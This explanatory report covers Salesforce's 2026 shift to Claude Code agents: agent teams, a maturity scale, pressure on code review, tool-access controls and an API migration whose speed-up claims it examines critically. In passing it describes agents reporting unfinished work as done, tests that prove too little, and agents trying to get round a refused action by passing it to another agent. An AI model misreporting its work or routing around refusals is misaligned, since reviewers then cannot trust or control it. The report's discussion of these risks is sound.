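# Salesforce's move to Claude Code agents for software development

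## What Salesforce announced and what came before it

On 12 May 2026 the American software company Salesforce announced that it had made Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, the primary AI agent tool of its whole engineering organisation. Srinivas Tallapragada, the company's head of engineering, made the announcement in a post titled *How the Salesforce Engineering Organization Became Truly Agentic*. He wrote that Salesforce had rolled the tool out to all its engineers and had then removed all token limits, which had capped how much they could use it. He also wrote that AI agents were now writing and reviewing code, generating tests and managing deployments, which put new code into live service.

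He gave these figures, all but the last of them comparing April 2026 with April 2025:

- Work items completed per developer: up 50.8%.
- Pull requests merged per developer: up 79%.
- Effective Output score, a machine-learning estimate of the value of delivered code: up 151.3%.
- Incidents that customers notice, per merged pull request: down 47.1%.
- Bugs with associated customer cases, per pull request: down 46.7%.
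- One migration of 33 API endpoints (addresses through which other programs request a function or data from a service): 13 days, against an estimate of 231 person-days, a person-day being the work one person does in one day.

Claude Code became the main tool among several, and most of the organisation had already been using AI coding tools for about a year. *Salesforce claims AI agents cut a 231-day migration to 13 days*, The Decoder's news report on the post, overstated the change of tool by describing a shift of the entire development process to agents running on Claude Code.

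### The company and a bug fix

Salesforce sells online software that businesses use to keep track of their customers across sales, service, marketing and web shops. It also sells Agentforce, a platform on which those businesses can build their own AI agents. Salesforce's own engineers use Claude Code to write the software it sells. The company describes itself as a $40 billion business with hundreds of thousands of customers and 15,000 engineers.

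Salesforce's code varies widely in age and structure. The company has been writing software for more than 25 years, and new services run alongside much older systems. The "Core monolith" is a single codebase with hundreds of thousands of files. It was too big for the first AI editor that Salesforce promoted widely, according to Yancey's *Building Sustainable Enterprise AI Adoption* (September 2025). Other teams maintain small, separate services. Dieken's *How AI-Enabled Tooling Boosted Code Output 30%* mentions Java on Oracle, .NET on Windows and Python on Linux, and adds that at first no single tool suited everybody.

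An invented example helps explain the announcement's terms. Suppose a customer notices that a monthly sales report omits sales from the last day of the month. Someone on the responsible team records the fault in the team's tracking system as a work item, which many engineers would call a ticket. An engineer picks it up, opens Claude Code in the project and describes the problem in ordinary English.

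An older coding assistant would have suggested the next few lines and left the rest to the engineer. Claude Code is an agent, an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a code editor, a terminal and tests, and checks its own results. It searches the project for the code that builds the report, finds a date comparison that stops a day early and corrects it. It then writes a test with a sale on the 31st and runs the project's tests. If one fails, it reads the error message and tries again. Everything the model reads and writes is counted in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*, a page of the Claude Code documentation, explains that usage is also billed by the token. A token limit therefore caps how much of this work an engineer can hand over.

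Once the tests pass, the engineer opens a pull request, a set of proposed code changes for colleagues to review. Appajodu, Hardas and Wei wrote in *The AI-Native Engineer* in August 2025 that every pull request at Salesforce needed a human reviewer. The reviewer might ask for another test, for February in a leap year, and the engineer might pass that request straight back to the agent. When the reviewer is satisfied, the engineer merges the pull request, adding the change to the shared code, and closes the work item. In this example, one work item led to one merged pull request, but a large feature could easily need a dozen.

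### CodeGenie, Cursor and the 2025 order

Salesforce built its first widely used coding assistant, CodeGenie, itself. It decided to do so in 2023, according to Apparao in *Turbocharging Developer Productivity*, an October 2024 interview. CodeGenie started as autocomplete inside the code editor. Salesforce then added a chat window that could explain code, write tests and look for bugs, and by the time of the interview was working on multi-step solutions that spanned several files. CodeGenie's developers had trained it further on the company's private code. In *The Rise of AI Developer Tools* (March 2025), Salesforce reported that its developers had accepted more than 7 million lines from CodeGenie and were saving over 30,000 hours a month. Across 15,000 developers, that is about two hours each per month.

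The bigger push came in spring 2025, when Salesforce told all its development teams to use AI tools in their daily work. *How Salesforce Engineering Operationalized AI Productivity at Scale*, by Wei, Shankar and Nimmagadda, described this "AI tooling baseline" on 23 June. The default agents were CodeGenie and Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI from a company of the same name. Adoption passed 90% within three weeks across six engineering "clouds", Salesforce's word for its product divisions: Data Cloud, Platform, Agentforce, MuleSoft, Tableau and Heroku. It stayed at that level for six more weeks, so Salesforce must have given the order by about 21 April. More than 475 engineers used up their default token limits and got higher ones, a year before Salesforce dropped the limits.

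Accounts are inconsistent about how voluntary adoption was. Wei and colleagues report that leadership directed teams to use the tools, but also that the tools did not spread because of a mandate. Yancey, who ran a group of more than 1,300 engineers, recalled that leadership's early messages "focused loudly" on tools like Cursor. Tallapragada said in Salesforce's *How We Got Our Engineers Using AI* (2025) that adoption had taken both a mandate from above and enthusiasm from below, which seems about right.

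Engineers also had to adapt Cursor to the old code. Because the Core monolith was so large, Yancey's group had Cursor load only the modules each team worked on. This covered nearly all daily work, except for the rare change that cuts across many modules. Another team used Cursor to write tests for older code that had less than 10% test coverage. The time per module fell from 26 engineer-days to four, according to Analytics India Magazine's *90% of Salesforce’s Engineers Use Cursor Every Single Day*.

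That headline reflects one side of a disagreement about how widely Salesforce engineers used Cursor. In January 2026 Cursor published a customer story about Salesforce, and the magazine reported from it that over 20,000 engineers, more than 90% of the total, were using the product daily. The aggregator Plushcap still lists the story under its original title, *Salesforce ships higher-quality code across 20,000 developers with Cursor*. Cursor has since rewritten the page without a note explaining the change. The page now gives adoption as 75% and the users as "thousands of engineers", and it describes the tool as "more widely used" instead of used by "nearly every single engineer".

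The revised version is more reliable because Cursor itself dropped the higher numbers, which were also inconsistent with Salesforce's headcount. If 20,000 daily users were 90% of its engineers, Salesforce would have more than 22,000 engineers. Apparao counted over 15,000 developers in 2024, and Salesforce still gave a figure of 15,000 engineers in September 2026. Martin reports in *AI Can't Replace Software Engineers Yet, Marc Benioff Says* that Benioff, the chief executive, used the same number on a podcast in 2026. Cursor's 75% share is also compatible with 90% or more of engineers using AI tools of any kind, which is what most of Salesforce's own adoption figures measure.

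| Source and date | Reported adoption | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, June 2025 | over 90% | engineers using AI tools, six clouds |
| Appajodu and colleagues, August 2025 | 94% | "active adoption" of AI in engineering |
| Yancey, September 2025 | over 95% | AI tools, one group of over 1,300 engineers |
| Dieken, December 2025 | over 85% | eligible engineers using AI tools weekly |
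| Cursor, revised page | 75% | Cursor alone, engineering organisation |

The rows don't form a trend because their definitions differ too much, and the drop to 85% in December may be due only to a stricter test (weekly use). None of the rows measures Claude Code use.

Salesforce developers were already using Claude Code by then. Tallapragada's post of 9 December 2025 listed it among their daily tools, together with Cursor, CodeGenie and Windsurf, another AI code editor. Salesforce's policy at that point was to let developers pick a tool for each task. It put its controls in a shared gateway, which registered the tools that agents could call, enforced permissions and kept an audit trail. A week later Dieken, the company's chief availability officer, described the same arrangement as a portfolio. Cursor and Windsurf generated code and tests, while Claude Code, which runs from the command line,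 had the smaller job of automation and scripting.

### The pilot and the roll-out

Claude Code's place in that portfolio changed in 2026. Salesforce began with a 30-day pilot in March. It did not describe the pilot publicly until 9 September, in a post by Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, its President and CTO of Product Engineering & Research. Over 200 engineers took part, a little over 1% of the company's engineers, from roughly 44 teams in 10 product clouds. Salesforce deliberately chose a mix of engineers, including some who worked on new code and others who worked on tangled legacy systems, and both sceptics and early enthusiasts. They used the agent for new features, migrations and routine maintenance.

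Krishnaprasad wrote that the pilot was meant to test whether Salesforce could trust Claude Code on the systems its customers depend on, not to show that the tool worked. Salesforce also wanted to find out where the rest of the organisation would slow development once coding sped up. Both are sensible things to test, and the mix of teams suits them. But the post gives no measurements from the pilot and no criteria for success, so readers have only the company's word that the 30 days established trust.

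The roll-out to everyone followed quickly. Anthropic helped to run the training, managers repeated the message at every meeting, and "champions" passed on what they had learned from team to team. Salesforce has not given an exact starting date, but the general roll-out must have begun between the end of March, when the 30-day pilot finished, and the announcement on 12 May. The headline figures are for April 2026, so they include at most about a month of Claude Code as everybody's primary tool. They are compared with figures for April 2025, around when the drive to get engineers onto Cursor and CodeGenie began. The reported changes therefore cover a whole year of AI adoption, and the move to Claude Code is the last and shortest part of it.

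Alongside the roll-out, Salesforce challenged every engineering team to "achieve exponential productivity in 90 days". Krishnaprasad attached no number to this target. He used "exponential" loosely, to mean a jump too large for a team to reach by speeding up its existing routine, so the team would have to redesign it. He considered failures useful because they showed a team which approval chain or dependency on another team was holding it back. He did not report how many teams fell short. The company-wide figures in his post, for July 2026, were higher than April's, with merged pull requests per developer up 88.1% from a year earlier.

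Salesforce did not require engineers to use only Claude Code, even during the switch. In April 2026, between the pilot and the announcement, Dan Fernandez, a vice president of product, told the newsletter Engineering Leadership in *3 Key AI Trends and How Salesforce Engineers use AI* (2026) that engineers could use Claude Code, Cursor or any other tool they preferred. He compared the choice to the old argument between users of the text editors vim and emacs. On the podcast, Benioff credited Anthropic's models, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor together. The training was also deliberately general. In July, Mann explained in *How Salesforce Built an Agentic Engineering Enablement Strategy* that the training team had built its framework around habits such as delegating and verifying, because it would have to rebuild a course on one product whenever that product changed.

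The company's two posts conflict in their wording. In May the opening summary credited the results partly to "standardizing on Claude Code". In September Krishnaprasad wrote that teams "didn't standardize on a single tool" and that engineers now had additional tools to choose from. The likeliest reading is that Salesforce chose a default, paid for everyone to use it without limits, and kept the alternatives available. Krishnaprasad also argued in September that no organisation could safely build its infrastructure around one model or provider indefinitely, and that Salesforce was setting up its own so that it could change the underlying model.

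## How engineers and agents divide the work

AI coding tools differ in who plans a change, who makes it and who checks it. With code completion, which is how CodeGenie started, the engineer plans and writes the change, and the tool suggests the next few lines. A chat assistant answers questions and drafts longer pieces of code, but the engineer still has to add the draft to the project, run it and test it. In agent-based development, as in the earlier bug fix, the engineer describes the desired result, and the agent plans the change, makes it and does the first checks before a person reviews it.

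| Tool | Who plans | Who acts | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Engineer | Engineer, with suggested lines | Engineer, line by line |
| Chat assistant | Engineer, with advice from the model | Engineer, using the model's draft | Engineer, by running the draft |
| Agent | Agent, from an outcome the engineer states | Agent | Agent first, then a person |

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, classify completion and chat as "assistants" and treat agents as a separate technology. Using work records from 718 firms, the two Harvard researchers estimate that assistants raised the number of pull requests by about 5%, too little to distinguish from chance, and that agents raised it by 23%.

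In *The Agent Coding Maturity Curve*, a June 2026 post on Salesforce's engineering blog, Richard Pack reserves the term "Agent Coding" for systems in which each agent has a defined role and limits, and something else verifies its work. An engineer asking a single agent to fix a bug is only a first step toward such a system.

### One feature from request to merge

The faulty sales report in the earlier example needed a single agent. Suppose the same customers now want the report emailed to them on the first of every month. This larger task requires a settings page, a scheduler, an email template and a change to the code that controls who can see which figures. The feature is invented, but the steps below follow Anthropic's documentation and Salesforce's descriptions.

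Salesforce wrote in May that its engineers now "describe the outcome" and leave coordinated agents to work out the steps. For a report, for example, a good description would state that it must arrive by 7 a.m. in each recipient's time zone and that nobody may receive figures for a region they cannot open in the product. A colleague who had worked on these reports for years might already know both requirements, but an agent has only the description and whatever it can find in the project.

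Claude Code gets some of its information about a project from CLAUDE.md, a text file of standing instructions that cover how to build and test the program, where things are, and which conventions the team follows. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code loads this file at the start of every session because each session otherwise begins with a fresh context (everything the model has in view at one moment). Anthropic recommends keeping the file under 200 lines, since Claude follows longer files less reliably. Teams with a large codebase can add more CLAUDE.md files in subdirectories, which Claude Code loads only when it reads code there.

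Longer procedures belong in skills, reusable packages of instructions and scripts that each teach the agent one kind of task. Claude at first sees only a short description of each installed skill. When a task calls for one, Claude opens the skill's main file and then any others it needs. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* illustrates this with a skill for PDF documents. The engineer in the example might have a skill for adding a scheduled job, with the naming rules and a script that registers the job. Salesforce maintains a shared library of skills, the Salesforce Foundation Plugins. It reported that these made agents more accurate on an internal benchmark of Salesforce-specific tasks and cut unnecessary cost, but it gave no scores.

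An orchestrating agent then splits the work. It might start subagents, which each do a limited part of the task in their own context. Each subagent has its own instructions and permissions, and the engineer can restrict its tools, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. The subagent returns only a summary, so if it reads 200 files to find where the product checks regional access, the orchestrating agent receives the answer but not the files.

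Alternatively, the agent could lead an agent team. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a lead that draws up a shared task list and starts "teammates", each a full Claude Code session. Teammates claim tasks from the list and can message each other directly. A task that depends on another stays locked until the other is complete, so no agent starts connecting the email to the scheduler before the scheduler is built. Teammates load the CLAUDE.md file and skills, but they do not receive the lead's conversation with the engineer, so the teammate writing the email code will not have the rule about regional figures unless the lead passes it on.

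Agents that edit the same folder at the same time can overwrite each other's changes. Claude Code can prevent this with worktrees, a feature of the version control system Git that gives each agent a separate working copy of the repository. One subagent can then build the settings page while another writes the scheduler. Each runs the project's tests in its own copy, reads the failures and tries again. In an agent team, the engineer can also set up a hook, a script that Claude Code runs whenever an agent marks a task as complete. If the script finds a failing test, it blocks the completion and sends the agent the reason.

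An agent that wrote none of the code then compares the result with the engineer's description. Suppose the agent that built the scheduler took "7 a.m." to mean 7 a.m. on the server's clock. Its tests would make the same assumption, so they would all pass. A validator that starts from the engineer's sentence about time zones has a fair chance of catching the mistake, but one running on the same model might well repeat it.

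Finally, a person reviews the pull request and decides whether to accept it. Salesforce required human review in 2025, and in Pack's account of 2026, even the most independent agents still hand their work to a person at the end.

### Twenty agents and forty features

Pack has run this process on a much larger scale. He had up to twenty agents work across fourteen worktrees to implement a plan for forty new features, produced in Claude Code's read-only planning mode. He then started another agent to validate the results and a "worktree consolidator" agent to combine them.

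The example shows that one engineer can start such a run. Pack does not report how long it took, what it cost or how many of the forty features reached customers, so the example cannot be used to judge productivity.

Twenty agents is also well above the three to five teammates that Anthropic recommends starting with, at five or six tasks each. If each feature counted as one task, forty features would call for seven or eight teammates. Anthropic warns that each extra teammate uses more tokens and needs more coordination, and that beyond some point the work stops getting proportionally faster. But Anthropic has also built a command that divides one large change among 5 to 30 subagents, each with its own worktree and pull request (*Run agents in parallel*). Those subagents mostly work alone, so the number of agents probably matters less than how much they need to coordinate.

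Pack and Anthropic also differ over shared files. Pack allows parallel agents to work on the same file as long as each has its own worktree. Anthropic says that agent teams do not put teammates in separate worktrees, and it recommends that each teammate own different files. Pack's method therefore needs extra setup. Worktrees also only postpone some problems until the copies are combined, when two sensible changes to the same function can still produce wrong code. Pack therefore wants the consolidator to show which conflicts it resolved and what it tested after combining the copies.

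Pack also wants to separate "doing, checking, accepting, and merging". The time-zone mistake shows why the agent that did the work should not be the only one to check it. Accepting a feature takes a different kind of judgment, because it can work exactly as described and still be a bad idea or conflict with plans the agents don't know about. He leaves this decision to the developer. Merging needs its own tests because changes can fail when combined, even if each one passed separately.

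Claude Code's defaults don't guarantee this separation. An engineer can have a teammate write a plan and send it to the lead for approval before editing anything, but according to Anthropic, Claude Code approves the plan automatically and the lead never examines it. The engineer still gets the usual permission prompts for whatever the teammate then edits or runs.

Pack trusts an agent's work only if it comes with "proof of work", meaning evidence that the agent did what the engineer asked. A report that the work is "done" is not enough. Pack wants to see the tests the agent ran, how much of the code they covered, a matching test for each feature, the relevant log lines, and steps for reproducing any failure it found. He also wants a clear explanation of anything the agent could not finish. For the emailed report, good evidence would include a test in which recipients in Tokyo and Chicago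 both receive the email by 7 a.m. local time.

This kind of evidence can still mislead. Test coverage is the share of the code that the tests run, but a test can run a line without checking that its result is correct. Pack complains of agents whose tests "prove too little", so he asks for a separate validator to challenge the evidence before anyone relies on it. The validator may be another agent, an automated check or a human reviewer.

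### The nine stages

Pack places these practices on a nine-stage scale, the Agent Coding Maturity Curve, which Salesforce distributed across its engineering organisation. He based it on his own experience, internal data and feedback, and conversations with nearly a hundred developers. He says stages can overlap and people may go through them in a different order.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
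| 1. Tool euphoria | An engineer sees an agent write working code and judges it by its best moments |
| 2. Everything becomes code | Checklists, investigations and small chores become scripts |
| 3. Skills proliferation | Engineers build and share many skills, often untested |
| 4. Reliability reckoning | Engineers discover that good answers do not make a reliable process |
| 5. Standardised tooling and workflows | Teams test the skills and keep the ones that work |
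| 6. Agent team orchestration | One engineer manages teams of agents working in parallel |
| 7. Manager of agent managers | A control screen tracks many teams and shows where they need a human |
| 8. Scheduled and event-driven coding | A timer or event starts an agent, which prepares the work and pauses for review |
| 9. Trusted automation and autonomy | An agent carries the work through to a tested change, then submits it for review |

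Confidence rises quickly at first, to what Pack calls the "Peak of Demos", and falls at stage 4. By then engineers have connected the agent's code to real systems, where it breaks architectural rules or relies on unstated requirements. Pack attributes much of this to engineers giving the agent vague requirements and leaving out architectural knowledge that exists only in people's heads. He considers the drop healthy because it replaces inflated confidence with judgment. Confidence recovers at stage 5, once engineers have tools that have been tested.

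This is plausible, but Pack did not measure confidence over time. He presents the chart as an analogy to the popular Dunning-Kruger curve, in which beginners are overconfident, and says he is not reporting a psychological finding about individual developers.

Salesforce set out to move all its engineers to stage 6 and beyond. Krishnaprasad argued in September that individual gains turn into measured results for customers at those stages. He added that the gap between an engineer who has an agent write a function and one who directs agents through a whole migration "shows up in productivity data". He published neither that data nor the number of engineers at each stage, so outsiders can't tell how close Salesforce is to its goal or whether stage 6 is the right goal.

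The goal also depends on agent teams, a Claude Code feature that Anthropic still labels experimental and ships switched off. Pack calls agent teams "non-negotiable" for serious work. Resuming a session does not restore the teammates that were running in it. Teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as complete, which blocks the tasks that depend on it, and the lead agent sometimes treats the team's work as finished when it isn't. An engineer can direct several agents without this feature by using subagents or separate sessions, but Pack's description of stage 6 is specifically about teams.

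Reaching stage 6 also changes how large a task should be. Pack concludes that if a typical work item can't keep a team of agents busy for a meaningful time, it was sized for humans and is too small. Anthropic prefers self-contained pieces such as a function, a test file or a review, and warns that agents given too much to do can go wrong for a long time before anyone notices. The two recommendations are compatible if the engineer hands over a large feature and the lead agent divides it into small tasks. But a company whose engineers follow Pack will put more into each work item than it used to, so its counts of work items from before and after the change won't be directly comparable.

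Stage 7 addresses the difficulty of managing several teams of agents at once, which arises in stage 6. The engineer has to remember what each team is doing, notice when one is stuck and decide which results are ready. Some Salesforce engineers built their own software for this because no vendor sold quite what they needed, and it spread across the whole organisation. Krishnaprasad cited it as an example of a culture in which engineers build the tools they lack and share them.

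From stage 8 onwards, an agent can start work without being asked. Suppose a customer complains at 2 a.m. that the emailed sales report is blank. At stage 8, the bug report starts an agent, which gathers the logs, identifies the likely files and drafts a plan. It then stops until an engineer reviews the plan in the morning. At stage 9, the agent goes on to reproduce the fault, write the fix, generate and run tests, and prepare a summary with its evidence. The engineer reviews the finished package in the morning and decides whether to accept it.

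People review the work at both stages, but at stage 9 they catch a wrong idea later, after the agent has built on it. That matters little for a blank email, but most engineers would probably want to see the plan first for a change to how the product stores customer records.

Salesforce had at least one agent that fits stage 9 before Pack published his scale. In December 2025 it described an agent that looks for gaps in test coverage, writes and validates the missing tests, and submits pull requests for human review. The agent does one narrow job in which mistakes are fairly easy to spot. An engineer could reasonably rely on it and still be at stage 4 with everything else, so a single stage number doesn't show how much one person's use of agents varies by task.

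### Four levels and the fear of ranking

Salesforce's training team thought that nine stages were accurate but too many to keep in mind. Mann cites research on learning and organisational change for a practical limit of four or five steps. Other teams had meanwhile produced their own schemes, including a five-level model and a two-by-two grid. The training team combined the common ground into four proficiency levels:

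- AI-Assisted: the engineer stops writing every line and treats AI as a first collaborator.
- AI-Validating: the engineer learns to verify AI output instead of trusting it.
- AI-Orchestrating: the engineer designs systems in which several agents work towards a larger outcome.
- AI-Native: the engineer turns a personal way of working into a standard that others can use.

Mann's first three levels correspond roughly to Pack's stages 1 to 3, 4 and 5, and 6 onwards. Her fourth level is for engineers who help their colleagues, while Pack's scale ends with agents that need less human involvement while they work. An engineer could therefore reach Mann's top level without ever letting an agent start work on its own.

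Salesforce acknowledged that "plenty" of engineers were sceptical of the idea of a scale at first. They feared that the curve would keep moving and that somebody would always be at the bottom, however much they improved. Krishnaprasad answered that the curve was a shared map of the organisation's progress, not a permanent ranking of individuals. Mann likewise said the four levels were never meant as a scoring system or a dashboard.

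The engineers were right that the curve would move. Pack says stage 9 is only the farthest he has seen anyone get, and he expects that to change soon. Managers also use the curve in coaching, asking engineers where they are on it and what would take them to the next stage. Engineers may reasonably take these questions from their manager as an assessment, whatever the training team intended. Mann responded by judging the programme by changes in behaviour. She reports that engineers at the weekly sessions moved from asking how to get better output to asking where human judgment still mattered. Attendance fell over the same period. She attributes this to people having outgrown the basics, though some may have lost interest.

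### The load moves to review and testing

When agents make code easier to write, people and machines have more of it to read and test. Salesforce had this problem before it made Claude Code its main tool. In December 2025, the company admitted that AI had made code review harder. Reviewers were "drowning in volume" and also had to look for subtle bugs and security holes that called for different review methods.

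The following month, Appajodu and Boyapati reported in *Scaling Code Reviews* that the volume of code had grown by about 30% and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 changed lines. Reviews were taking longer every quarter, except for the largest pull requests, where review time had levelled off or fallen. Larger changes should take longer to read, so Appajodu and Boyapati concluded that reviewers were no longer engaging meaningfully with the largest ones.

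The pressure on reviewers has very likely grown since then. If each merged pull request still needs a human reviewer, and the same developers do the reviewing, a 79% rise in merged pull requests per developer also means 79% more reviews per developer. Smaller pull requests would reduce the added work, but Pack's preference for larger units of work suggests that pull requests may be getting larger.

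Salesforce's main response was PRizm, an AI review tool that grew out of one engineer's suggestion at a weekly demonstration session. GitHub, where Salesforce's teams review code, normally shows a pull request file by file. In the invented example, a reviewer would see the settings page, the scheduler and the access rules as separate lists of changed lines and have to work out how they fit together. PRizm tries to work out what the developer was doing. It first splits the change at file, function and module boundaries to keep logical units intact. It then groups the pieces by purpose and merges groups that overlap or depend on each other. The reviewer can then read the access rule alongside the email code that relies on it.

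PRizm also draws on the work item, earlier pull requests and past defects. It marks possible vulnerabilities by file and line, suggests fixes and shows its reasoning so the reviewer can disagree. A full analysis of a large pull request can take five minutes, so PRizm starts it when the developer opens the request, then stores the result. Developers can get its comments in their code editor before anyone else sees the change.

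This is a sensible design for the problem. Appajodu and Boyapati report that early use inside Salesforce showed the approach could scale, but they give no figures for defects caught or review time before and after. A clear summary could also make it easier to approve a change without reading it. Useful measures would be review time on the largest pull requests, which was the original warning sign, and the number of defects PRizm's reviewers miss.

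Independent evidence confirms that review is a bottleneck at other companies too. Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted coding agents early with firms that adopted them later or not at all, using about 300 million work events recorded up to March 2026. After adoption, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. Lines of code rose by 30%, but there was no statistically significant rise in completed tasks, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The shorter reviews of very large changes at Salesforce were a worse sign than these longer reviews, because reviewers who write more comments are at least still reading the code.

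Agents also put pressure on automated testing. Development teams use continuous integration (CI), which runs tests automatically when someone submits a change. Agents submit more changes and may try several times before one works. The number of CI jobs at Anthropic rose 25-fold in six months, according to its *Agentic coding is straining CI*. Its engineers made three patches to the service that selected tests for each change before they found a lasting solution. Salesforce has not published an equivalent figure, and its increase may be much smaller because Anthropic uses its own agents very heavily, but Salesforce's test systems face pressure in the same direction.

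A company can pay to run more tests, but human attention is harder to expand. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, much as Salesforce's engineers did. Fortune's *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for a human.

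One response is to remove some of the waiting. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* attributes the stalled gains from coding agents to unchanged approval gates, reviews and handoffs. (SDLC stands for software development lifecycle, the process from idea to running product.) In a discussion titled "Burn It All Down", Pack argues that teams should drop the steps that are no longer justified, but he exempts safety and engineering discipline. The two kinds of step are hard to tell apart because a security review and an approval left over from old distrust between two departments can show up as the same delay on a chart. The approval adds only delay, but a company may not find out what the security review was preventing until after removing it.

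### What agents may touch, and what still goes wrong

Salesforce controls agents' access to tools through a shared gateway that uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. If an agent working on the emailed report needs to look up past delivery failures, for example, the gateway checks whether Salesforce has registered that tool and whether the agent has permission to use it. The gateway also records the request so that someone can later reconstruct what happened. Salesforce also vets the ready-made AI configurations that engineers can choose from its internal marketplace, AgentExchange.

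This kind of gateway controls the tools that agents reach through it. Claude Code can also edit files and run commands on an engineer's own computer, and those actions need separate rules. A team might write "never push directly to main" in its CLAUDE.md file, meaning that nobody should change the shared code without a pull request. Claude will usually comply, but Anthropic states that Claude treats the file as context and that nothing enforces it. To make the rule binding, an administrator has to block the command in Claude Code's settings, which apply regardless of the model's output.

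In May Salesforce listed several things that were "still genuinely hard". One was the quality of CLAUDE.md files, which varied widely between teams and considerably affected the quality of the output. A file can be out of date, or so long that the agent overlooks half of it. It can also contain two contradictory rules, and Claude may then pick one arbitrarily. Anthropic advises adding a line when Claude makes the same mistake twice or when a reviewer catches something it should have known. The team behind the 33-endpoint migration updated its written rules in a similar way after each round of review. But this takes steady maintenance, which a team under pressure to deliver can easily put off.

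Long sessions were another difficulty. As an agent works, its context fills with file contents, error messages and abandoned attempts. Krishnaprasad wrote in September that even relevant extra information can crowd out what matters, so an agent may do worse late in a session than at the start. It also costs more to run by then. Engineers can clear the history, ask Claude Code to condense it, or give a messy search to a subagent. Each choice risks losing something the agent will need later, which is presumably why Salesforce called managing context a craft.

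The third was security. An agent with access to records can itself run a command that deletes the wrong ones, whereas an engineer who gets that command from a chat assistant has a chance to notice the mistake before running it. Salesforce acknowledged that a misconfigured tool has a bigger "blast radius" when agents can act, and said it was investing heavily in securing the whole process.

Agent teams can increase the damage further, because teammates normally start with the lead's permissions. Anthropic warns that if an engineer runs the lead with permission prompts turned off, every teammate runs without them too. In a run the size of Pack's, one careless setting would apply to twenty agents. Claude Code provides some protection against agents misleading each other by labeling messages that come from other agents. A teammate therefore cannot give consent on the engineer's behalf, and a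 teammate that has been refused an action cannot get around the refusal by passing the action to another agent.

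## The API migration: 231 person-days against 13 days

Salesforce used one project as an example in its May announcement. The team behind Agentforce Commerce, its software for online shops, had to move 33 API endpoints to a "cloud-native" architecture, in which separate services run on cloud servers and engineers can update each one independently. Salesforce estimated that the work would take a team working "the traditional way" roughly 231 person-days. Using Claude, the team took 13 days, which Salesforce described as eighteen times faster.

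### Moving one endpoint

Salesforce did not describe the endpoints, so this example is invented. When a shopper opens a phone app, the app requests the contents of the shopper's basket from an endpoint. The old endpoint returns a list of products, with prices in cents and the shopper's full name in a single field. The new system stores prices as decimal amounts with a currency code and keeps first and last names separate. An engineer first has to match the old fields to the new ones, which is called schema mapping. The engineer then rewrites the code that fetches the basket, writes tests for it and updates the documentation for other developers.

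The awkward part is usually undocumented behaviour. For example, the old endpoint might return an empty basket for an expired basket, where most engineers would expect an error. Some shop's app may depend on that, so the new endpoint has to do the same, or the team has to warn the shop.

An experienced engineer would find few of these steps hard but would have to repeat them 33 times. Tallapragada said manual mapping, testing and documentation trapped teams in "months of low-leverage toil".

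Agents suit this work because the old API already shows what the new one should return. An agent can send the same request to both endpoints and compare the replies as often as it needs to, without asking anyone. Anthropic gives similar reasons in a guide to migrating code with Claude Code. The old code serves as a specification, existing tests can check the new code, and each failed build or test identifies the next thing to fix. The pieces are also largely independent, so many agents can work at once. Anthropic has an interest in recommending its own product for big jobs, but these reasons are sound.

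Most engineering work lacks this advantage. In the earlier example of the emailed sales report, there was no old version from which an agent could learn that "7 a.m." meant the recipient's time zone. A large saving on a migration is therefore weak evidence that agents would save as much on new features, and Salesforce chose the migration as its example.

### Written rules and unattended loops

The Commerce team used Claude to write a set of rules in Markdown, a simple plain-text format, and paired them with reference implementations, which are finished pieces of code for the agents to imitate. For the basket, a rule might require a currency code on every price, and the reference implementation would show an endpoint that already does this. Agents can also copy many small structural details from a finished example that nobody would think to put in a rule.

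Agents then built, fixed and validated the code in a loop, without manual intervention. On the basket endpoint, for example, the first build might fail because the code still refers to the old name field. The agent corrects this and builds again. If a test then fails because a price of 19.90 comes back as 19.9, the agent fixes the formatting and repeats the loop. The team ran migrations in parallel in isolated environments, much like the worktrees described earlier, which produced several pull requests at the same time.

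The team used every round of review comments to update the rules. For example, if a reviewer noticed that the new basket endpoint gave an error for expired baskets, the team could correct that endpoint and add a rule covering the other endpoints. At Anthropic, when reviewers keep finding the same mistake, engineers add a sentence to the rulebook and have agents regenerate the affected files instead of patching the code by hand. Writing a good rule may take longer than fixing one file, so the method is most useful when many similar files are still to come.

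Salesforce reported that the output became more accurate and was "near production-ready", so it presumably still needed some finishing work. The migration took five pull requests. The largest covered 21 endpoints with 100% test coverage, and the other four covered the remaining 12. The team may have started with a few endpoints, improved the rules and then run most of the rest as one batch, though Salesforce did not give the order. Twenty-one endpoints is a lot to review at once, and Appajodu and Boyapati had warned only months earlier that Salesforce's reviewers were no longer engaging properly with the largest pull requests.

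### Effort and elapsed time

The 231 person-days come from multiplying 33 endpoints by seven person-days each. That figure measures effort, whereas the 13 days appear to be elapsed time. Salesforce did not say in May how many people worked on the project. Dividing 231 by 13 gives 17.8, which Salesforce rounded to 18, but that ratio is the saving in effort only if one person did all the work.

| People working full-time for 13 days | Person-days used | Reduction in effort |
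|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 17.8-fold |
| 3 | 39 | 5.9-fold |
| 5 | 65 | 3.6-fold |
| 10 | 130 | 1.8-fold |

A team of 18 would have used 234 person-days and saved nothing, but a team that large seems unlikely for 33 endpoints. Salesforce said in the same post that it was experimenting with units of one or three people, but it did not connect those experiments with this migration. Even the 3.6-fold reduction would be a very good result, because it would cut the effort per endpoint from seven person-days to about two.

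Comparing speeds gives the same answer. Five people working by hand would need about 46 working days to do 231 person-days of work, assuming they could divide it perfectly, so finishing in 13 days is 3.6 times as fast. The speed-up is eighteenfold only if a five-person team using agents is compared with a single engineer working by hand.

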